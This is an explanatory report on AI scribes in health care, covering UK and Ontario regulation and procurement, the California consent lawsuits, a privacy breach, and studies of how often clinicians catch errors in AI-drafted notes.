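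Essex LMC, a committee that represents local GPs, restates the letter's requirements in *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026). Practices were not to use products that fell short of NHS standards, and they had to complete both assessments before deployment. The letter also required scribes to have medical device status, which NHS England addressed again in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). According to the extract in Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025), liability for a non-compliant product would fall on "the local NHS trust, primary care practice or individual clinicians". A GP who adopted a scribe on a colleague's tip could therefore be personally liable for the vendor's failure to meet the standards.

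Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) wrote in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that the letter revealed that many clinicians were unaware of their legal obligations when using digital tools. They based this on their own clinical and commercial work and did not say how many.

Of the 136 past users in Derksen and colleagues' survey, only 12 (9%) said they had stopped because of an official communication. More mentioned a lack of support from their practice (44) or worries about legal liability (38). One passage of the paper gives the number of past users as 236, but this is a misprint, since the three groups add up to 598 only with 136.

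The figure is weak evidence that GPs ignored the letter. Past users had stopped 6.6 months before the survey on average, so many of them stopped before June. Some of those who cited liability may also have had the letter in mind. Current users may have been complying with the letter, because it allowed GPs to use compliant products, and Accurx says that its scribe meets all of NHS England's guidance. However, Derksen and colleagues note that only a handful of vendors had taken steps of their own to meet NHS standards. With 34 products in use, some GPs were probably using scribes that did not meet those standards, though the survey cannot show how many.

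NHS England now has a national registry of scribe suppliers, which could make it easier for a GP to check a product. But the suppliers certify themselves, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, so a practice that relies on the registry is still relying on the suppliers' own claims.

### Asking for consent and finding errors

A month before Derksen and colleagues' survey, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, asked 1,003 UK GPs about scribes and found that 141 (14%) used them, compared with 40% in Derksen and colleagues' sample. Use is unlikely to have tripled in a month. Blease and colleagues recruited through an online network for doctors, while Derksen and colleagues used a market research company that paid each GP £20, and their sample was younger and more male than the profession. Neither percentage is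 a reliable estimate for all British GPs. The 40% for scribes alone looks high, since 28% of 2,108 respondents to a Nuffield Trust survey that Derksen and colleagues cite used AI tools of any kind.

Of the 141 users, 89 (63%) said they routinely obtained consent before using the scribe. Most of these said that no more than one patient in ten declined. One GP who never asked said she had not asked before using a Dictaphone for referral letters either, and that "there is no difference". Unlike a Dictaphone used for letters, an ambient scribe also records the patient, though there would be little difference at the practice in Kafico's guide, where the GP dictates alone.

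NHS England says clinicians do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, so the GPs who did not routinely ask were not necessarily breaking a rule. NHS England also says clinicians should respect an objection, but patients can object only if they know about the scribe. One GP in the survey relied on notices throughout the practice, on consulting room doors and desks, which would inform only the patients who read them.

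Among the users, 32% found errors often or always, and 44% found them in 10% to 30% of documents. Most rated the errors insignificant, minor or moderate, but 20 users (14%) rated them significant to critical. Users most often reported extra errors when several patients or carers were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's first language was not English (31%).

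These are only the errors that GPs noticed. About 41% of users said they corrected nearly every document, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The second group may have had better drafts or may have read them less carefully, and a survey cannot show which.

Vendors that rely on user reports can also miss errors, because a doctor who signs a note without noticing an invented symptom will not report it. Heidi, for example, told the American Psychiatric Association that hallucinations occurred in fewer than 1% of sessions, a figure based on user feedback and checks by its own clinicians.

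### The lawsuits in California

Patients in California have sued over AI scribes that they say recorded them without their consent. State law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. Both lawsuits described here concern a scribe from Abridge, and no court is known to have tested the allegations.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in late November 2025 and is seeking to represent other patients in a class action. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco) describes the complaint. Saucedo says he learned of the recording only when he read the notes of his July appointment. According to the notes, he had been told about the recording and had consented. He says neither was true, and alleges that Abridge's software automatically inserted such statements into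 patients' charts. He also says when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. According to the lawsuit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

If the allegation about the notes is true, clinicians missed an error that takes no technical knowledge to catch. A doctor knows whether she asked the patient for permission, even though she cannot see which servers hold the audio. It is unclear whether the language model wrote the sentence about permission or the software added the same one to every note. If the software added it, Sharp or Abridge could have corrected the problem for all patients at once, without relying on each doctor to notice it.

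Sharp has not publicly answered the allegations. In a statement published by ArcaMax, it said patient safety and privacy were its top priorities and that it could not comment on pending litigation.

In April 2026 three patients filed a similar proposed class action in federal court against two other health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the health systems used Abridge without obtaining meaningful, informed consent. Hughes, in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, quotes their claim that they received no "clear notice" that an AI platform would record them or that their conversations would be sent outside the clinic. The patients are suing the health systems, but not Abridge, under the federal wiretapping law and two California privacy laws.

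The law firm Alston & Bird points out that, on the patients' theory, the violation occurs when the recording is made. Prompt deletion, a ban on using the data to train AI, and a HIPAA-compliant contract with the vendor would then be no defence. A doctor could understand exactly where the data goes and still expose her employer to a claim by not asking the patient first. In April 2026, Alston & Bird described the case as at an early stage. No ruling in either lawsuit seems to have been reported since, and neither Sutter nor MemorialCare appears to have replied publicly.

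### A hospital meeting in Ontario

In the California cases, the health systems had chosen the scribe. At a hospital in Ontario, an unapproved transcription tool recorded doctors discussing their patients. The province's Information and Privacy Commissioner describes in *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) how the tool, Otter.ai, recorded an online meeting of liver specialists on 23 September 2024.

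The Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in 2023. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* explains how Otter got into the meeting. The physician had used his personal email address for internal communications while he worked at the hospital. The hospital closed his work account when he left, but his personal address stayed on the invitation list. In September 2024 he downloaded Otter and gave it access to his calendar, which still contained the meetings. Otter can join meetings it finds in a calendar, transcribe them and send the results to the other participants without the user doing anything further.

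The doctors at the meeting discussed seven inpatients. Otter then emailed a transcript and summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital, according to Captain Compliance's *The AI Scribe Breach That Exposed Patients*. The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner on 17 December, twelve weeks after the meeting. An up-to-date invitation list would have kept Otter out, regardless of what the doctors knew about how it worked.

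## How Ontario approved AI scribes and left checking to doctors

Nobody had approved the tool that recorded the liver specialists' meeting. Ontario has since drawn up a list of approved AI scribes. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), Auditor General Shelley Spence examined how 20 vendors got onto the list. The vendors had supplied most of the evidence themselves, and the province approved all 20 even though every product had made mistakes in its tests. A doctor who picks a scribe from the list might still reasonably assume that somebody has checked it.

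### How vendors passed

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran the competition in consultation with the health ministry, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. The vendor list took effect in April 2025. Doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists can buy from vendors on the list or buy any other scribe.

The competition had two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that did went on to the second stage, where Supply Ontario scored them out of 530 points. The pass mark was 371, or 70%.

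| Criterion | Maximum score | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 63 | 45 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
| Outside audit of security controls | 20 | 7 |
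| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy counted for 4% of the points and presence in Ontario for 30%. Supply Ontario set no minimum score for any single criterion, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy (20 points), system security (63) and bias controls (10) and still get 437 of the 530 points. A vendor that also scored zero for the other security measures, which were the outside audit and the threat and privacy assessments (30 points in total), could still pass with 407.

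A vendor could lose 159 points and still pass, and presence in Ontario was worth 159 points. A company with no presence in the province therefore needed full marks for everything else, including accuracy, while a local company could pass with no marks for accuracy. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. But their average total was 34 points above the pass mark, so a typical vendor would have passed without its accuracy points.

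Spence recommended giving more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. Supply Ontario disagreed, arguing that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together gave them enough. Vendors had to meet the mandatory requirements before they could be scored, but they did so by declaring that they met them. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, which could matter more than the weights. A minimum for accuracy, for example, would prevent a vendor from making up for inaccurate notes with points for having a local office.

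Eleven of the 20 vendors also submitted no outside audit report or security certification, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. The rules let vendors give a date for supplying such documents, and all 20 declared they had them. Supply Ontario says its current contracts require an outside audit report every year.

Supply Ontario also relied on the vendors' own statements that they process and store data in Canada. An Ontario doctor who tells a patient that the recording stays in the country may well be right, but she is repeating what the vendor told Supply Ontario. Accurx's scribe sends audio through two other companies, so knowing where a vendor's own servers are would not be enough to confirm that the recording stays in Canada.

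### Two simulated consultations

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their products and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health assessed.

Nine of the 20 approved products invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Another invention was "no masses found". Another doctor reading that would assume somebody had examined the patient, and might not look for a lump. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

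These results are weak evidence of how often a doctor would come across such errors. Each product wrote only two notes, and the Auditor General of Ontario reports how many products made each type of error, not how many errors they made. A single easily misheard drug name in one recording could account for most of the 12 products that got a drug wrong.

The products may also be worse than the results suggest, because nobody watched the vendors generate the notes. The vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best version. Spence recommended live demonstrations, which Supply Ontario said it would consider. Live demonstrations are evidently practical, since a national programme that offered funded scribe licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians used them when selecting vendors, according to the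 C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026).

Supply Ontario did not ask for bias test results either. Vendors only had to describe how they limit bias, so the province had no evidence of how well the products work for patients with different accents.

### The minister's defence and the consultant's

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed the findings. In a Canadian Press report published by the broadcaster CJME, he said medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, and that the errors had come up only in testing. He also said doctors using scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week.

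Crawford was right that the errors came from test recordings, but doctors were already using scribes, as his figure for time saved implies. Spence replied that her doctor had used one at a recent appointment. She asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards. The audit did not examine patients' records, so it does not show that the errors stopped once doctors began using the products.

Will Falk, a consultant who has written a report on AI in Canadian health care, argued more convincingly in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that the tests covered software from 2024, which vendors have since improved, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Paul Forman, a family physician quoted in the same article, values scribes but agrees that doctors must check their output.

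Both of Falk's points are fair, since two years is a long time in AI and testing drafts doesn't establish what is in the notes doctors sign. But Ontario tested only the software, and if scribes are safe only because doctors review the drafts, somebody needs to test that review too.

### Three scribes in 2026

More recent software also makes errors. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British clinicians with actors playing the patients, 45 came from a set of American outpatient encounters, and Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40.

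They used AI models to look for errors. One model went through every note 12 times and listed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. They then used two models from different companies to try to refute each of these, and a third to settle disagreements. This left 618 verified errors. Some of these describe the same mistake twice, so the share of notes affected is a more useful figure. At least one verified error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%.

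Some of the errors were serious. One scribe halved the maximum dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the three scribes wrote up telephone consultations as though the doctor had physically examined the patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

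The scribes had no access to patient records, which probably made the result worse. They sometimes made up a patient's name or sex, for example, which a scribe connected to the record could have taken from there. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Clinicians checked a small sample of the models' work. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had also included candidates that the models had rejected, nine for the first clinician and four for the second, and the clinicians judged all of those to be real errors too. The models may have rejected many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

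The standard of proof makes an even bigger difference. When Fox and colleagues told the same model to accept candidate errors more readily, it confirmed 79% of a sample, compared with 9.3% under the strict instructions. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore learns very little from a vendor's error rate unless the vendor explains how it counted errors. Heidi's figure of fewer than 1% of sessions, for instance, covers only hallucinations.

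This also makes it hard to tell whether scribes have improved since Ontario's tests. If 31.3% of notes contain an error and errors in different notes are independent, a product that writes two notes has a 1 − 0.687² = 53% chance of making at least one error. We would then expect about 11 of 20 products to make an error, but in Ontario all 20 did. The older products may have been worse, but the evaluators may also have been stricter about what they counted as an error, or the two consultations may have been harder. If 97% of notes contain an error, as they do by the loosest standard, all 20 products would probably make an error today as well.

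Fox works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI output and would benefit if hospitals wanted more of this evaluation. But the team has published its prompts and all 618 findings, so others can check them.

Doctors make errors in their own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. They also cite a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, in which the human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. Neither result shows what happens when a doctor corrects an AI draft, which is how clinics are supposed to use scribes.

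### What a sign-off proves

OntarioMD told doctors to review the drafts, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. Spence recommended that vendors have the software require doctors to attest that they have reviewed the note. Supply Ontario agreed to work with vendors to determine whether this is feasible for future procurements, but that commitment does not cover products already on the list.

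A sign-off proves only that somebody using the doctor's account clicked a button at a certain time. The doctor may not have read the note, let alone compared it with what the patient said. Anyone relying on the sign-off is relying on her own statement that she checked the note, much as the first stage of the procurement relied on the vendors' statements about their products.

Even a doctor who really checks the note before signing it can catch some errors more easily than others. If she reads "no masses found," she may remember that she never examined the patient, and she can compare a drug's name with the prescription. A missing detail about the patient's mental health is harder to notice, because nothing in the note shows that it was left out.

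A forced sign-off could still help by reminding doctors to read the draft and making it harder to file one by accident. It would also make it easier to hold a doctor responsible for an error. That seems fair if she had time to check the note, but less fair if her clinic has already filled the hours the scribe was supposed to save. Crawford's figure of five to seven hours saved a week must depend partly on how carefully doctors read the drafts.

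Hospitals could collect better evidence than a click. The software could log how long a note was open and what the doctor changed. Staff could also compare a sample of signed notes with the transcripts to see how many errors remain after doctors' review. NHS England advises organisations to audit clinical notes regularly and to collect their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

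### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, heard several accounts of AI scribe errors that a patient had noticed and the professional had not. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), published on 16 July, draws on 44 stories from members of the public and a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults. One patient, who also worked in health care, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The clinic eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo.

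Newspapers reported the findings at the end of August, with more examples. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a scribe that dropped the first word from a test result of "null demyelination", so the patient appeared to have the kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

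The stories cannot show how common such errors are, because people volunteered them and those with a bad experience had more reason to write in. But patients can report only the errors they see and recognise. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, although many of their appointments may not have involved one. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more errors than clinicians make in their own notes.

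In the poll, 69% of people said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output. A required sign-off would give them that commitment, but it could also reassure them more than it should.

### Whether British scribes are medical devices

Spence cited the United Kingdom as a country with stricter rules. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England issued guidance in April 2025 directing NHS organisations to use only scribes registered with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. But Stanciuc reported in August 2026 that none of the 27 scribes in use in England was regulated as a medical device.

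The conflict arose mainly because the rules changed in between. NHS England published its first guidance on 27 April 2025. It required a scribe to be registered if its use of generative AI, for example to summarise, made it a medical device, according to *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* by the law firm Burges Salmon. The June letter was firmer and set Class I as the minimum for any scribe that summarises consultations, according to SSLMCs, a body that represents GPs.

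Suppliers also needed Class I registration to join NHS England's registry, as the Royal College of Physicians notes in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. The registry opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026).

Then, on 29 July 2026, the regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under this guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters, or suggests clinical codes for conditions that somebody mentioned. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it only summarises but its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis". NHS England has revised its guidance to match and now expects registration only "as applicable".

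The expectation Spence described therefore existed when she did the audit, but it no longer applies to ordinary scribes. Some scribes in use are regulated, however. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes TORTUS, a scribe whose manufacturer had declared it a Class I device. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 scribes on the market in November 2025. Nine claimed Class I status, and six were definitely on the MHRA's register. Any scribe sold to suggest diagnoses is also subject to device law, even if its manufacturer has not registered it.

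Class I registration was also weaker evidence of safety than Spence's comparison implies. The MHRA requires certification by an outside body only for Class IIa devices and above, so a manufacturer could declare its own scribe to be Class I, as the manufacturer of TORTUS did. Registration gave the manufacturer legal duties, but it did not mean that anyone independent had measured the errors in the scribe's notes. NHS England's registry does not provide this measurement either, because its staff check only that suppliers' submissions are complete. In Canada, scribes generally fall outside the national device rules, as a participant noted at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting where Spence presented her audit.

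The Royal College of Physicians expects the change in the British rules to put more responsibility for inaccurate notes on individual clinicians and NHS trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object to relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. On the day the new guidance came out, NHS England and the MHRA told hospital boards in a joint letter that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving what a scribe produces.

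In all the MHRA's examples of scribes that are not medical devices, a clinician reviews the output. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucination, but an unintended output does not by itself change a product's purpose, so it need not make the product a device. A scribe that adds an invented physical examination to the note of a telephone call can therefore still legally be an administrative tool, and the doctor who signs the note has to catch the error.

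## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

To find out how often doctors catch AI errors, such as an invented examination, researchers have to give them flawed output and see what they do with it. In one experiment, most doctors sent patients replies that contained serious mistakes. In another, doctors removed most of the unsupported statements from discharge summaries but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. However, missed errors matter less when a tool rarely makes any, and at some tasks AI is now more accurate than the doctors who would check it.

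### How the experiments work

Researchers usually plant the errors themselves, so they know what clinicians should catch. With unaltered output, someone has to find the errors first, and even experts disagree about them. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* describes a study in which evaluators agreed only moderately on the type of each hallucination and how dangerous it was.

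A planted error has to be believable but definitely wrong. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, researchers had ChatGPT draft short fictional cases, some with deliberately incorrect recommendations. They compared the diagnoses with a textbook, and a physician then confirmed that each recommendation was right or wrong as intended. The detection rate depends heavily on how the errors are written, because clinicians will catch more of them if they are cruder.

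The experimental setting can distort the result in either direction. Volunteers may be unusually careful, partly because nobody interrupts them. But the patient is fictional, so they can't check a note against their memory of the consultation, and they know that a missed error won't harm anyone. Errors are also unusually common. In the experiments described here that used planted errors, between 22% and 50% of the output was wrong. Seeing an error every few minutes may make reviewers suspicious, when they might have stopped looking if errors appeared once a month.

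Experiments that report a detection rate should also report the share of correct AI output that clinicians reject, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless as a reviewer.

### Replies to patients

In an experiment described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The doctors edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

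At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Five noticed the error in the reply about the child. With so few doctors, the true detection rate for that error could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%, but even at 47%, most doctors would miss it.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty reply unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the reply but left the error in. A hospital that treated any edit as proof of a proper check would have counted those replies as properly checked.

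Of the 20 doctors, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% (15 doctors) believed the drafts were safe to use. Nineteen had sent at least one reply containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe. This is direct evidence that doctors' opinions of a tool can be a poor guide to how well they supervise it.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but to test it they would have needed a second group of doctors reviewing drafts with more errors. They would also have needed doctors to answer the same messages without drafts, to see how many would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway.

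Junior clinicians did worse in a September 2026 experiment that Ashoo describes. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and did no better when more was at stake for the patient. In 13% of cases, a clinician found no hallucinations in any of the scenarios.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a large study of an online patient portal with AI-drafted replies. The drafts contained errors and unnecessary details, which can take doctors extra time to fix. A busy doctor therefore has a reason to skim, since the drafts save her time only if she finds little to correct.

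### Errors in real discharge summaries

A trial at a children's emergency department avoided the problem of artificial errors by studying errors an AI model made in normal use. The physician Yesil (2026) gives the main results in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

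Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. What they corrected depended very much on the type of error:

| Type of error | In the drafts | Corrected by doctors | Left in | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Both types | 44 | 24 | 20 | 55% |

The numbers are small, but a gap of 55 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. A doctor who has just seen a child is likely to notice a sentence about something that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it often makes sense. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and a doctor reading quickly may see a medical term where she expected one and move on.

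The 82% may slightly overstate how often the doctors noticed errors, because a doctor who deletes a false sentence just to shorten the summary removes the error even if she didn't notice it. This problem doesn't arise with abbreviations, since expanding one correctly takes a deliberate edit.

None of the errors in the final medical records was serious, and families understood the AI-assisted documents as well as the conventional ones. But only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%, which would affect many children in a busy department. The researchers also left 36 of the 153 children out of the analysis, and the trial took place at a single hospital.

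Yesil concludes that hospitals should compare the unedited drafts with the signed records, because the number of edits does not show what doctors missed. Biro's experiment supports this. The comparison does not require planted errors or volunteers.

### Fabricated research findings

Doctors also use AI to summarise medical research, and they can't check these summaries against their memory of a consultation. In an experiment described in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026), 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Two contained accurate claims, and two contained false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors then said whether they would act on each abstract.

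The doctors would have acted on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of 40 false ones (58%). They rejected 9 accurate abstracts and 17 false ones, a detection rate of 43%. The acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points, though Yesil writes that the doctors fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones. The study is too small to settle how well doctors can tell the two apart. Its results are compatible with no ability at all and with moderate ability.

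Yesil also attributes the doctors' mistakes to polished writing, but the experiment cannot establish this. The true and false abstracts scored almost the same for structure and grammar, and nobody gave the doctors a badly written version for comparison. The doctors gave higher marks for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on. They may have trusted those abstracts because of the style, or found the claims convincing and marked everything else generously.

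The experiment measured how well doctors judge a claim by reading it. A doctor at work could look up the original study, which would expose most fabrications within minutes. But she might not look it up if the claim already seemed right to her.

### Whether training and experience help

If doctors miss errors because they don't know how AI fails, training should help. Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT along with their usual resources. Half the doctors received sound recommendations,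 and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

Doctors who received sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

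These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If that group also got 90.5% right on the three cases with sound advice, it must have got about 62% right on the other three to average 76.1%. The doctors who read the faulty advice probably did worse than that, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Still, doctors chose the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases with faulty advice, so many of them either ignored it or recognized that it was wrong.

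Qazi and colleagues established that 20 hours of training, far more than most doctors have had, leaves a large problem unsolved. Ashoo takes their trial to show that training made no difference, but it can't show that because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give the same faulty advice to trained and untrained doctors.

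Training may also do more to help doctors benefit from good advice than to protect them from bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors with AI training gain more from language models.

Medical experience offers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

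| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. A hospital whose radiologists use a good AI product might therefore think its junior radiologists are as capable as its senior ones until the product makes a mistake. But when the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. Knowledge of medicine seems to matter at least as much as knowledge of AI for catching these errors, although no experiment described here compares the two directly.

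Doctors may defer to AI less in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. The evidence is weaker than that, because two doctors who reach the same conclusion will write similar notes even if one of them copied it. The comparison also cannot show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

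### Explanations and links to sources

Another common proposal is to show doctors explanations of the AI's predictions so that they can see where its reasoning goes wrong. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this with hospital clinicians, using AI models they had deliberately biased. The explanations highlighted the areas of a chest X-ray that the model had relied on. Clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate when they saw the biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

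Language models can give fluent explanations for their answers, which might be easier to check than a highlighted X-ray but could also be more persuasive. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The result may not hold for experienced doctors, who have more knowledge to check an explanation against.

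Explanations seem to affect professionals and the public differently. This is the central finding of a study by Xu and colleagues of AI for diagnosing skin disease, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and discussed in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. People also deferred to the AI more when they saw its advice first, and most when the advice came with an explanation. A product could therefore ask doctors for their own diagnosis before showing the AI's, although doctors in a hurry would probably find this annoying.

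Links to sources are more promising in one respect, because a doctor can check a source without relying on the model. Ashoo divides this check into three steps: confirming that the source exists and contains the claim, that the model has interpreted it correctly, and that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. A link makes the first step much easier. The second takes far longer, since the doctor needs to know the study well enough to notice, for example, that it excluded patients like hers. Completing the third requires her to do nearly all the work she wanted the AI to do.

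Ashoo cites a 2026 study in which the evidence supported only 60% to 65% of what three OpenAI models wrote in medical assessments. American rules on clinical software assume that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. This is realistic when the recommendation rests on a single citation, but much less so when it draws on a dozen.

### How many errors remain

Detection rates this low do not make a tool unsafe if it makes few errors to begin with. The share of notes that still contain an error after review is

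remaining errors = error rate × (1 − detection rate),

assuming that no note has more than one error and that reviewers add none of their own. Multiplying by the number of notes gives the number of errors that stay in the record.

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 notes with a tool that makes an error in 12% of them, and doctors catch half of the errors. (The 12% figure comes from Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), about a tool built into one hospital's record system. The other figures are invented.) The hospital is considering two replacements and expects doctors to relax and catch only a quarter of the errors with either.

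| Tool | Errors in 1,000 notes | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Much better tool | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |
| Slightly better tool | 100 | 25% | 25 | 75 |

Doctors catch a smaller share of the much better tool's errors, but the record still ends up with half as many errors as it does with the current tool. The slightly better tool makes the record worse, because the doctors' loss of vigilance outweighs the improvement in the software. The current tool leaves 60 errors in 1,000 notes after review, so any tool that makes fewer than 60 is an improvement even if nobody reads its drafts.

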